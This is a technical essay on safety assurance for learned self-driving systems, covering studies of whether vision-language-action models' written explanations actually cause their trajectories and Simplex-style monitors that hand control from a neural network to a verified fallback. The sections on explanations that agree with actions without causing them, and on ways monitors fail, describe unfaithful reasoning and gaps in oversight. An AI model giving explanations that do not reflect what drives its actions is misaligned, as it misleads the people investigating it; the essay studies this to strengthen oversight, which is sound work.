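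### Does the stated reasoning cause the action?

Some driving networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write an explanation such as "stop for the lorry blocking the lane", and then output a trajectory. Nvidia's Alpamayo is one, and Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as using video to reason and show its logic. The text could replace the missing trace by linking an action to a reason that an engineer could compare with a requirement, but only if the action depends on the text.

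Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They kept the images the same, edited the text the model had written, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the trajectory moved. Because a model might react to any change in wording, they subtracted its response to a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

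Among text edits, those that changed the meaning had the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5. Rewriting its decision moved the trajectory an average of 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it did, which is about 19% of the 3.28 m shift from blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they changed what it said. The average effects were 15.65% of the camera response for AutoVLA and 3.26% for ORION. These two models depended on having some text in that position, but much less on its meaning.

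The researchers also checked whether unedited explanations matched the actions. When an explanation described a move to the left or right, they looked at which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on the DriveLM data | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, on Nvidia's data | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version | 59 of 121 |

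The Alpamayo models did no better than chance on this measure. It may understate their performance, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck and returns to its lane can finish on either side of where it started. The edited-text experiment doesn't have that weakness.

AutoVLA, the more instructive case for safety, produces text that usually agrees with its trajectory, yet changing the meaning of the text has little effect. This is probably because the text and the trajectory both come from the same images and driving instructions. Such text can be a fair summary of what the car is about to do, but an investigator can't learn from it why the car does it. For example, the text could give the lorry as the reason for stopping when the car was responding to the warning triangle.

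Erasing objects from the images gave a more encouraging result. When the researchers removed the object a model had given as its reason, the new text consistently stopped mentioning that object, though the new trajectory didn't always match the new text.

Other studies also find a weak link between a model's answers about a scene and the trajectory it produces. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing. Models that answered better did not tend to produce more accurate trajectories. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the general-purpose model GPT-4o correctly described which lane the car was in, but its trajectory followed false information that the researchers had planted in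 the accompanying text.

None of these studies tested Waymo's or Tesla's systems. A carmaker could repeat the editing experiment on its own network, and would have to do so after each retraining. The carmaker can't use the text as a trace until the text's effect is large and reliable. A monitor that stopped the car whenever text and trajectory disagreed would also be impractical for a model like Alpamayo-1.5, because by this measure they disagree in more than half of its sideways moves.

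### Redundancy inside one network

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building redundancy into the network. Each kind of sensor has its own encoder network, which turns the sensor's data into embeddings, and a shared network combines the embeddings. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies information. The paper compares the separate encoders to the independent parts in ASIL decomposition, and the shared network to a voting mechanism.

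The comparison with a two-out-of-three voter is weak at the point where the paths meet, because the voter follows a rule that engineers can read and test in every combination, while the shared network learns its own. The learned rule may give the lidar very little weight whenever the camera's confidence is high, so a camera error can get through even when the lidar is right. A fault in the shared network also affects every path. The implementation that Kirchner and colleagues sketch merges the sensors earlier than their general design does, by converting the lidar data into an image and processing it with the camera image in one transformer. They report no experiments and leave the verification of independence to future work.

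The carmaker could test part of this by blanking one sensor at a time. If the car still brakes for the lorry with the camera off, the network can cope with a dead camera. The carmaker would also need to test misleading images from a working camera, since low sun or an unusual lorry is more likely than a blank picture to make the car miss an obstacle.

### The case for merging

Most modular cars were less well understood than the braking example suggests. Developers have usually judged perception by average scores, not by a contract like "within 2 m". *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects that almost all such scores ignore how errors affect the car, although missing an obstacle ahead is far more serious than missing one behind. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for and found errors that score well on perception tests but make the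 planner fail. So a modular car could also be unsafe even when its parts tested well, because nobody had written down what the planner needed.

A hand-chosen interface can also leave out something important. Many modular systems reduce the scene to boxes around known types of object. The 2020 survey gives the example of a ball on a motorway, which may be less dangerous to hit than to brake sharply for. If the engineers never listed "ball" as a type, the planner can't make that choice, whereas a network that receives the whole image could learn to. Elluswamy makes a broader version of this argument in a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" and argues that human values are easier to learn from driving data than to program.

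System requirements still apply after the components are merged. "The car stops before it reaches the lorry" refers only to the car and the lorry, so a tester can check it on a track without knowing how the car's software is built. Such a test also covers interface mistakes that tests of separate modules would miss.

Joint training can make a car safer by teaching one component to compensate for another's error. Suppose a distance network reports 1.2 times the true distance and nobody has noticed. A modular car designed to brake at a reading of 39.3 m would start braking at a true distance of about 33 m and hit the lorry ahead at about 7 m/s. Joint training would teach the decision network to brake at a reading of about 47 m, and the car would stop in time. However, this compensation also makes it impossible to swap either network separately.

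Whether merged networks fail less often in practice is disputed, mostly by companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, showed in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training on meaningful parts when accuracy has to be extremely high. Their proof covers particular cases, not driving in general. Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* later called the end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving. Wayve's funding announcement, published by Zenzic, calls it "the industry's chosen path".

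Waymo abandoned its many small modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale, but it also warns that a pure end-to-end network is hard to understand when it fails. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Axios also observed that a long, expensive race would reward Waymo's head start. Agarwal of General Motors, in *Compound AI*, likewise wants to keep end-to-end learning but restore structure where it matters most for validation. None of these arguments includes a comparison of the modular, end-to-end and combined designs in the same car on the same roads.

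### Safer, or shown to be safe

A merged network could be safer than a modular one even if there is less evidence of its safety. Suppose the modular car fails to stop for a lorry once in a million encounters, and the merged car once in five million. The merged car is safer, but nobody can observe these rates directly.

Suppose also that the modular car's maker can support a limit of one failure in 500,000 encounters by combining the braking proof with tests of each part. The merged car's maker has only tests of the complete car, which had no failures in 30,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, this supports a limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A regulator deciding on this evidence would approve the modular car first, even though it is more dangerous.

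The maker of the merged car could catch up by recording 1.5 million failure-free encounters, all with the same version. At its true failure rate, the car would have about a 74% chance of completing that many without a failure.

Waymo, which has the largest record to draw on here, reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. Although the figure is the company's own, it is considerable evidence that a jointly trained system with lidar, readable outputs and a separate check can be safer than human drivers where Waymo operates. It doesn't show what joint training contributed. Waymo also says it continuously retrains, tests and releases the system, so the record combines many versions, and each new version has driven no miles on the road when Waymo decides whether to release it.

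## How does a Simplex architecture take the learned component out of the safety argument?

The maker of a merged network has little evidence for each new version beyond tests of the whole car. A Simplex architecture adds a monitor that checks the car's situation many times a second and hands control from the network to a simple, verified fallback controller before it is too late for the fallback to stop the car. The proof that the car stops in time then depends on the monitor, the fallback and the brakes, and it holds even if the network is badly trained or produces nonsense.

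### Upgrading a factory while it runs

The idea comes from industrial control. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose researchers had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped the process completely.

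Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote didn't solve this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, however good the new one is. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues proposed analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements. In one of their examples, an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin can each keep an airline passenger alive. Engineers can therefore keep an old, trusted controller as a backup for a new one. In the group's demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. Audience members rewrote the control software while it ran and inserted whatever bugs they liked. According to the report, they could improve the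 control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct regardless of how the fast program works.

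A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a particular steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command is carried out. If it could, the command is safe to carry out even though its quality is unknown.

### Three parts and one contract

The design has an advanced controller (here the network), a fallback controller, and a monitor that chooses between them once every control period. Let x be the state of the system, which for the car is its speed and its distance from the lorry. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback is sure to keep the system safe. Let F(x) be all the states that the system could be in one period later if the network outputs the worst possible commands. The switching rule is:

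Leave the network in control only if F(x) ⊆ R. Otherwise use the fallback.

By induction, a system that starts in R is in R at every check. Suppose the state is in R now. If the rule leaves the network in control, the next state is in F(x) and therefore in R. If it selects the fallback, the next state is in R because the fallback never takes the system out of R. The states between checks have to be safe too, so engineers include them when they calculate F(x).

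The system's contract assumes that the system starts in R, that the monitor has the correct state, and that the machine behaves as the model predicts. It guarantees that no accident happens. The guarantee in the network's own contract permits every behaviour, so any network satisfies it, including a retrained one or one from a different supplier.

Larger systems have several controllers that depend on each other, such as those for mission planning, navigation and a vehicle's inner control loop. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with assume-guarantee contracts for such systems. Components can run unverified controllers while run-time checks ensure that their contracts hold, and the system property follows from those contracts.

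### The recoverable set of a linear system

Engineers can compute a recoverable set directly when the system is linear. Suppose its state x changes according to ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u is the command, and the fallback sets u = Kx. Under the fallback, the system follows ẋ = A_c x, with A_c = A + BK.

The engineers then look for a Lyapunov function. The online textbook *Underactuated Robotics* introduces this as a generalisation of energy: a positive quantity that shrinks as the system evolves. For a linear system they can try V(x) = xᵀPx. They choose a positive-definite matrix Q, meaning that xᵀQx is positive for every x except zero, and solve the Lyapunov equation for P:

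A_cᵀP + PA_c = −Q

If A_c is stable, the solution P is also positive definite. Under the fallback, V then changes at the rate −xᵀQx, which is negative whenever x ≠ 0. A system that starts in the ellipsoid of states with xᵀPx ≤ c therefore never leaves it under the fallback.

The engineers choose the largest c for which every state in the ellipsoid is safe and requires no more than the motors can deliver. For a limit of the form hᵀx ≤ 1, the largest value of hᵀx in the ellipsoid is √(c · hᵀP⁻¹h), so c can be at most 1/(hᵀP⁻¹h). The smallest of these bounds over all the limits is the c that defines the recoverable set.

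A toy system with a single state x shows why checking the current state isn't enough. Its dynamics are ẋ = x + u, so x moves away from zero when u = 0, and the motor can produce any u between −3 and 3. The fallback u = −3x gives ẋ = −2x, which brings x back to zero. With V = x², the recoverable set is all x between −1 and 1, where the fallback stays within the motor's limits.

Now let the network control the system for 0.1 seconds and push as hard as it can in the wrong direction, with u = 3. By the end of the period, x has become

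x · e^0.1 + 3(e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 1.105x + 0.316

This is at most 1 only if x starts at or below about 0.62. A monitor that waits until x reaches 1 could measure x at 0.99 on one check and at 1.41 on the next, outside the set that the engineers proved recoverable.

The toy system would survive this, because with the motor at full power the fallback can recover from any x between −3 and 3. The ellipsoid method found only a third of that range. The method is typically this cautious, which is safe but makes the monitor switch earlier than it needs to. For linear systems with linear limits, engineers can calculate the fallback and the switching rule together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems and see this as one reason Simplex isn't more widespread.

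### When the monitor must brake

The car's fallback is full braking, so the stopping distance gives the recoverable set and the car doesn't need a Lyapunov function. With the same 0.2 s delay and 6 m/s² braking as before, the set contains every state in which the gap to the lorry is at least 0.2v + v²/12, which is 37.3 m at 20 m/s.

Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 s, and that the engine can't accelerate the car by more than 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor has to allow for the following:

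1. The network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s.
2. The monitor then requests full braking. During the delay the car covers 0.2 × 20.3 = 4.06 m.
3. The brakes stop the car in 20.3²/12 = 34.34 m.

The total is about 40.4 m, so the monitor must brake unless the gap is at least that long. For a speed v, control period T, greatest acceleration a, delay τ and braking b, the network may stay in control only if

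gap ≥ vT + ½aT² + τ(v + aT) + (v + aT)²/(2b)

If the monitor compared the current gap only with the current stopping distance, it would leave the network in control at 37.4 m. If the network then accelerated, the gap at the next check would be 35.4 m and the car would hit the lorry at about 6 m/s, or 22 km/h.

The figure also assumes that the car doesn't accelerate during the delay. If the engine keeps accelerating the car at 3 m/s² until the brakes engage, the monitor needs a gap of 42.5 m. The fallback therefore has to cut engine power as well as request braking, and someone has to test that the power drops at once.

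This monitor would take over from the decision software in the braking proof at every lorry, because that software doesn't brake until the reading is 39.3 m. A network that slows gently, at 2 m/s² from 102 m away, stops 2 m short of the lorry and never triggers the monitor. The developers don't have to prove that the network does this, but passengers will feel harder braking if it doesn't.

Engineers can also lower the threshold by checking the network's actual command instead of the worst possible one, which is how Sha describes the rule. If the command is to hold the speed, the car travels 2 m in the next period and needs 37.3 m to stop, so the threshold is 39.3 m. The engineers then have to show that the engine carries out the command. All these figures assume the gap and speed are known, but a real monitor has to get both from sensors.

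### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems, each on a single board, in which a neural network is in control and a monitor can take over. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, separates the network from the monitor, the fallback and the motor commands.

In the first system, a network with 128 hidden neurons balances an upright pole at the end of a rotating arm by setting the motor voltage every 4 ms. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change, and a monitor calculates xᵀPx every 2 ms. When the value reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback, a linear controller, and it returns control to the network when the value drops below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. In one test, a push sent the pole towards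 instability under the network, and the fallback brought it back. Calculating xᵀPx never took more than 0.4 microseconds, while getting a command from the network took up to 3.98 ms, almost the whole 4 ms period.

The monitor checks only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because a single bad command could take the pole out of the ellipsoid and even out of the true recoverable set. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The toy system shows why this shortcut usually works, but without the prediction there is no proof. They tested the ellipsoid by simulating the pendulum from points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback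 failed.

The second system is a small rover that drives along a corridor about 2 m wide. Ten times a second, a lidar measures the distance ahead and at 45° to each side. The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and sets the speed and the rate of turn from these three distances. The rover uses a camera only to recognise the end of the course, and the monitor takes no input from the camera.

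| Zone around the rover | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Passes the network's command on unchanged |
| Outer zone | Limits the speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Middle zone | Limits the speed to 1 m/s |
| Inner zone | Stops the rover until a human operator confirms that it may continue |

When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 s. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's output, raising its maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover still reached the end of its 20 m course without a stop, but the monitor limited its speed several times.

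The researchers set the rover's zones by experiment instead of calculating a recoverable set, because the wheels slip on the floor. They tested the zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, which covers only the front. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in the narrow corridor. They argue that the side zones are large enough because the network's last layer can't output more than 1 m/s. The safety argument for side collisions therefore still depends on a property of the network, one that the simulated attack was designed to break.

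### Returning to the network and retraining it

Early Simplex systems were used to test new controllers, so a controller that failed could stay off until an engineer repaired it. A car needs to return control to its network after a temporary failure. Neural Simplex, a version for neural network controllers, adds rules for doing this, which Mehmood and colleagues call reverse switching. It also retrains the network while the system runs, using the situations in which the monitor intervened, so that the monitor intervenes less often.

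The Simplex safety proof remains valid after this retraining because it doesn't depend on the weights. The developers must still retest how well the car drives and how often it brakes unnecessarily, but the evidence that it stops for lorries remains valid. Regulators haven't taken up this possibility, and the first issue of ED-324 excludes models that keep learning in service.

Neural Simplex still requires engineers to verify the fallback in advance. This is easy for full braking in a straight line, but much harder for a fallback that steers around the lorry, or for an aircraft, which can't stop.

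### Checking a plan instead of verifying the fallback

Black-box Simplex removes this requirement. The fallback can be another neural network, or an optimisation program that sometimes fails, because the monitor checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it.

In every period, the advanced controller proposes one command. The fallback planner adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence on a model of the system. If the sequence keeps the system safe forever, for instance because it ends with a car at a standstill, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, the monitor discards the new sequence and carries out the next command from the stored one.

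Suppose the car is 41 m from the lorry at 20 m/s, and the plan is to hold the speed for 0.1 s and then brake fully. The car would start braking at 39 m and needs 37.3 m to stop, so the monitor accepts the plan. At the next check the car is at 39 m and the network again proposes holding the speed. The car would then start braking at 37 m, which is too late, so the monitor rejects the new plan. The car follows the stored plan instead, brakes fully, and stops with 1.7 m to spare.

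Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is safe whatever the two controllers output, given a safe plan at the start and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is again by induction, which works because the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. A monitor that rejected every plan would also meet these conditions, so they prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps control. It keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

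In a simulated test of the design, twelve robots each crossed a circle to the opposite side. Both controllers were optimisation programs. The monitor rejected ten plans, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The other test used up to 15 simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The advanced controller simply flew each one to the far side. The fallback planner used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that researchers had partly verified with solvers. These networks were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

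| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. Black-box Simplex changed the direct routes only as much as the limit required.

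The aircraft results rely on an exact model, because the monitor simulated a single future for each plan, with no wind and no error in the measured positions. With disturbances, the monitor has to calculate every state the system could reach, which took about 2 ms for seven robots with simple linear dynamics. The aircraft model is also slow to simulate. The program ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so for 15 aircraft a single processor could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. A late answer is never dangerous, because the stored plan takes over, but frequent late answers would leave the aircraft flying their backup plans.

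A car faces a similar problem with traffic. A plan to swerve around a lorry is safe only if the model covers everything the drivers in the next lane might do during the swerve.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor either accepts the network's command or replaces it. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can while keeping the state recoverable. Suppose the car is 40 m from the lorry at 20 m/s and the network commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². A Simplex monitor would replace this with full braking. A filter would apply about 1.85 m/s², the largest acceleration that leaves the car recoverable after 0.1 s.

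This would leave the car exactly at the edge of the recoverable set at the end of the period, where full braking is the only safe command left, even though it looks gentler. Filters usually avoid this with a control barrier function h(x), which is positive in the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires h to change at a rate of at least −αh for some constant α, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly near the edge.

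*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of these designs. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every period, and for many nonlinear systems there is no guarantee that it will finish in time or find a solution. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the control jerky and wears out the motors. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited motors is also an unsolved problem.

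Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around a lorry and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it.

The network can also correct its own command. In *Synergistic Simplex*, a design by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), the safety software sends the network the limit that its command broke and requests another command. The car uses the new command if it passes the check, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final command is always safe, provided the check never passes an unsafe command and the fallback always has a safe one available. The second attempt must also finish within the time that the monitor's calculation allows.

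### Choosing the recoverable set at run time

A recoverable set that engineers fix in advance must be valid in the worst conditions the system may meet. If the car may drive on wet roads where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the monitor's threshold at 20 m/s rises from 40.4 m to 57.6 m, even when the road is dry.

Jäger and colleagues avoid this by dividing the range of conditions into parts before the system enters service. For each part, they certify a region from which a fallback controller is sure to recover. At run time, the monitor assembles the region for the current conditions and can also choose among several fallback controllers. They tested this on a path-following robot in two kinds of simulation and on the real machine, where it protected the robot from a controller trained to imitate examples. The monitor's calculation took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, less than a tenth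 of the control period.

A car with such a monitor could use 40.4 m on dry roads and 57.6 m on wet ones, but it would need a reliable measurement of the grip, which would become as critical as the brakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how the machine responds, so that a Simplex design made for the healthy machine no longer works. They extend the architecture to cover such failures together with software faults.

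### Which part needs which assurance level

If the safety proof does not rely on the network's behavior, developers can reasonably ask to develop the network at a low assurance level and concentrate their effort on the monitor and fallback. Some aviation systems already work this way. Sha describes a flight control system that must reach Level A as a whole, although only the autopilot is certified to that level and the guidance system that steers it is too complex to certify above Level C. He also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the 747. The aircraft should fly within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

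For the car, the monitor and the full-braking fallback would get ASIL D, and the network could be developed under ordinary quality management. ASIL decomposition also permits this split. The monitor suits ASIL D because its main requirement is the inequality above. The 0.1 s in it traces to the monitor's schedule, the 3 m/s² to the engine, and the 6 m/s² and 0.2 s to the brake contract. If the carmaker fits a stronger engine, the trace leads to one line of code and its tests. The requirement trace, which stopped at the network's weights, is now complete for everything the proof uses.

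Sha lists three conditions for such a design, and each rules out a way for the network to defeat the monitor:

- **Protection.** Faults in the network must not corrupt the monitor or the fallback. The network therefore can't write to their memory or send commands to the brakes and engine directly. In the 1995 design, only the safety unit passes messages to the rest of the system, and Nesti and colleagues enforce the separation with the hypervisor.
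- **Timeliness.** The monitor and fallback have to run on time even if the network occupies its processor completely. Sha and colleagues suggested giving the safety unit a higher priority, or measuring how much processor time the new software uses. If the car's monitor could miss a single check, the network might be in control for 0.2 s, and the threshold at 20 m/s would rise to 43.5 m.
- **Fault tolerance.** The fallback has to work correctly despite every fault that the developers assume can happen. A common-cause failure that disables the network and the fallback together would break this condition.

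The monitor justifies the lower level only for the hazards it covers. The car's monitor prevents it from hitting the lorry ahead, but not from braking hard for no reason, which is a separate hazard. The carmaker could limit how hard the network may brake and leave harder braking to the fallback. Otherwise the network needs the assurance level that the second hazard requires. An aviation authority may also refuse the reduction, as it might for the runway sign classifier, in which case the applicant would have to base its case on the monitor and fallback.

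ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for these designs. It was published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It calls the approach run-time assurance and the untrusted part the complex function, which may be a neural network or any other software that developers can't fully verify. The developer surrounds the complex function with trusted parts that check the input data, monitor safety, switch control and carry out the recovery. The developer must develop these parts as rigorously as the hazard requires, keep the complex function from interfering with them, and show that the switch happens early enough for the recovery to succeed. The standard doesn't supply the thresholds, so an applicant has to derive its own equivalent of the 40.4 m from the aircraft's dynamics and defend it to the authority.

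## When does a monitor or fallback fail to protect the system?

The switching proof holds for any network, but only if the monitor has the correct gap and speed, the fallback can reach a safe state, and engineers have a formula for the accident they want to prevent. Each of these conditions sometimes fails on real roads. Monitors also intervene when nothing is wrong, which gives developers a reason to weaken them.

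### A monitor that reads the network's own output

At 20 m/s, the car's monitor brakes when the gap to the lorry falls below 40.4 m. If the monitor gets the gap from the learned distance software and that software misses the lorry, the monitor has no gap to compare with 40.4 m. It treats the road as clear, and the car hits the lorry at full speed.

Software has missed obstacles in several fatal crashes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) summarises four official reports on crashes under automated control. In three of the crashes, the software didn't detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

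One design adds a second, hand-written obstacle detector that uses lidar, which sends out laser beams stacked one above another. On an empty road, a line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is almost level. When a beam hits the back of a lorry, that line tilts upwards. If the tilt changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle. It doesn't identify the obstacle, because a car can avoid a collision without that information. The safety software compares these obstacles with the network's list and brakes if the network has missed one that the car could hit.

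Because the method is geometry, engineers can prove how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. They can then calculate a safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the formula, a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the distance within which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. In the researchers' simulation, the car braked at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 s, and the obstacle was 0.75 m tall, like the back of a saloon car. The formula gives a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a D of only about 21 m. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but its 32 beams spread out with distance and can pass above a low obstacle. The 0.01 s delay is also optimistic, because the worst times measured for the safety software add up to about 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

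With the same 21 m, the example car would have to stay below about 14 m/s (50 km/h), because it brakes less hard and its monitor runs only every 0.1 s. The detector would find a lorry from further away, but the speed limit has to be set for the lowest obstacle the carmaker promises to stop for. A better lidar largely solves this. For the 64-beam sensor on Waymo's cars, the calculated minimum height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m, which would be enough for the example car at up to about 28 m/s.

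Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. In 153 cases the reference box was too large or in the wrong place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into several boxes. Zero misses would support a miss rate of at most one in 2,500 if the obstacles were independent, but the same vehicles reappear in many frames, so the evidence is weaker.

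In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle. In a third of them, the vehicle was deleted from the network's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the car did as well as one that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, it collided more often.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not crossing traffic.
- The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps, which group points and filter out noise, are unproven.
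- Fog, dust, and very dark or transparent surfaces can stop the laser light from returning. The researchers estimate that haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. By their formula, the simulated car would have to slow to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog, and it would need a reliable measure of visibility to do so.
- The safety software doesn't intervene if the network detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer, since hitting it may be better than swerving into other vehicles.

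A carmaker could remove the last limit by feeding the lidar distance into the gap check, so that the car brakes whether or not the network has detected the lorry. But if the network also relies on the lidar, a lidar fault could affect both the network and the check. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can invalidate both the check and the fallback.

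### Borrowing the network's lane boundaries

The lidar detector has no information about lanes, so an obstacle beside the car's lane can make the car stop. Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this in Synergistic Simplex, which also lets the network correct a rejected command. The safety software takes lane boundaries from the network. If the network misses an obstacle, the safety software brakes when the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle when it is in an adjacent lane, and otherwise ignores it.

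The researchers made the network miss an obstacle in a driving simulator and ran each design 10 times:

| Missed obstacle | Outcome | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | Runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In the car's lane | Runs that finished the route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the next lane | Runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the next lane | Runs that finished the route | 10 | 1 | 7 |

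In the first test, runs ended when the car stopped, so neither safe design could finish. In a separate simulator, a planner that accepted the safety software's constraints finished 29 of 39 runs because it sometimes changed lanes before braking became necessary.

The safety proof depends on lane detection and obstacle detection being independent. The paper defines two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, even when they process the same sensor data. This definition rules out errors that pass from one function to the other, but low sun can still degrade both at once. In the experiments, both outputs also came from one end-to-end model.

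Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane boundaries anyway, just as it needs working brakes, so the safety software may assume them. I find this only partly convincing. Suppose the network misses the lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the lorry appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would stop the car, while Synergistic Simplex would release the throttle and the car would hit the lorry.

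Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety software. According to the paper's formulas, if both errors occur, the probability of an accident is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With all three values at 0.5, the probabilities are 50% and 62.5%, compared with 75% for the network alone. The researchers accept the extra risk of Synergistic Simplex because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong. How much this risk matters depends on how often the two errors occur together, which the experiments don't measure.

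### When stopping isn't safe

Full braking works as a fallback because a stationary car usually stays safe without further control, but a car stopped in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 15 m/s (56 km/h). The monitor's formula contains only the gap ahead, so it classifies the stationary car as safe.

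The carmaker could use a fallback that pulls onto the hard shoulder. That fallback has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and predict the traffic in the lanes it crosses, so engineers have much more to verify. Alternatively, the fallback could brake less hard when a vehicle is close behind, but then the monitor has to trigger it earlier.

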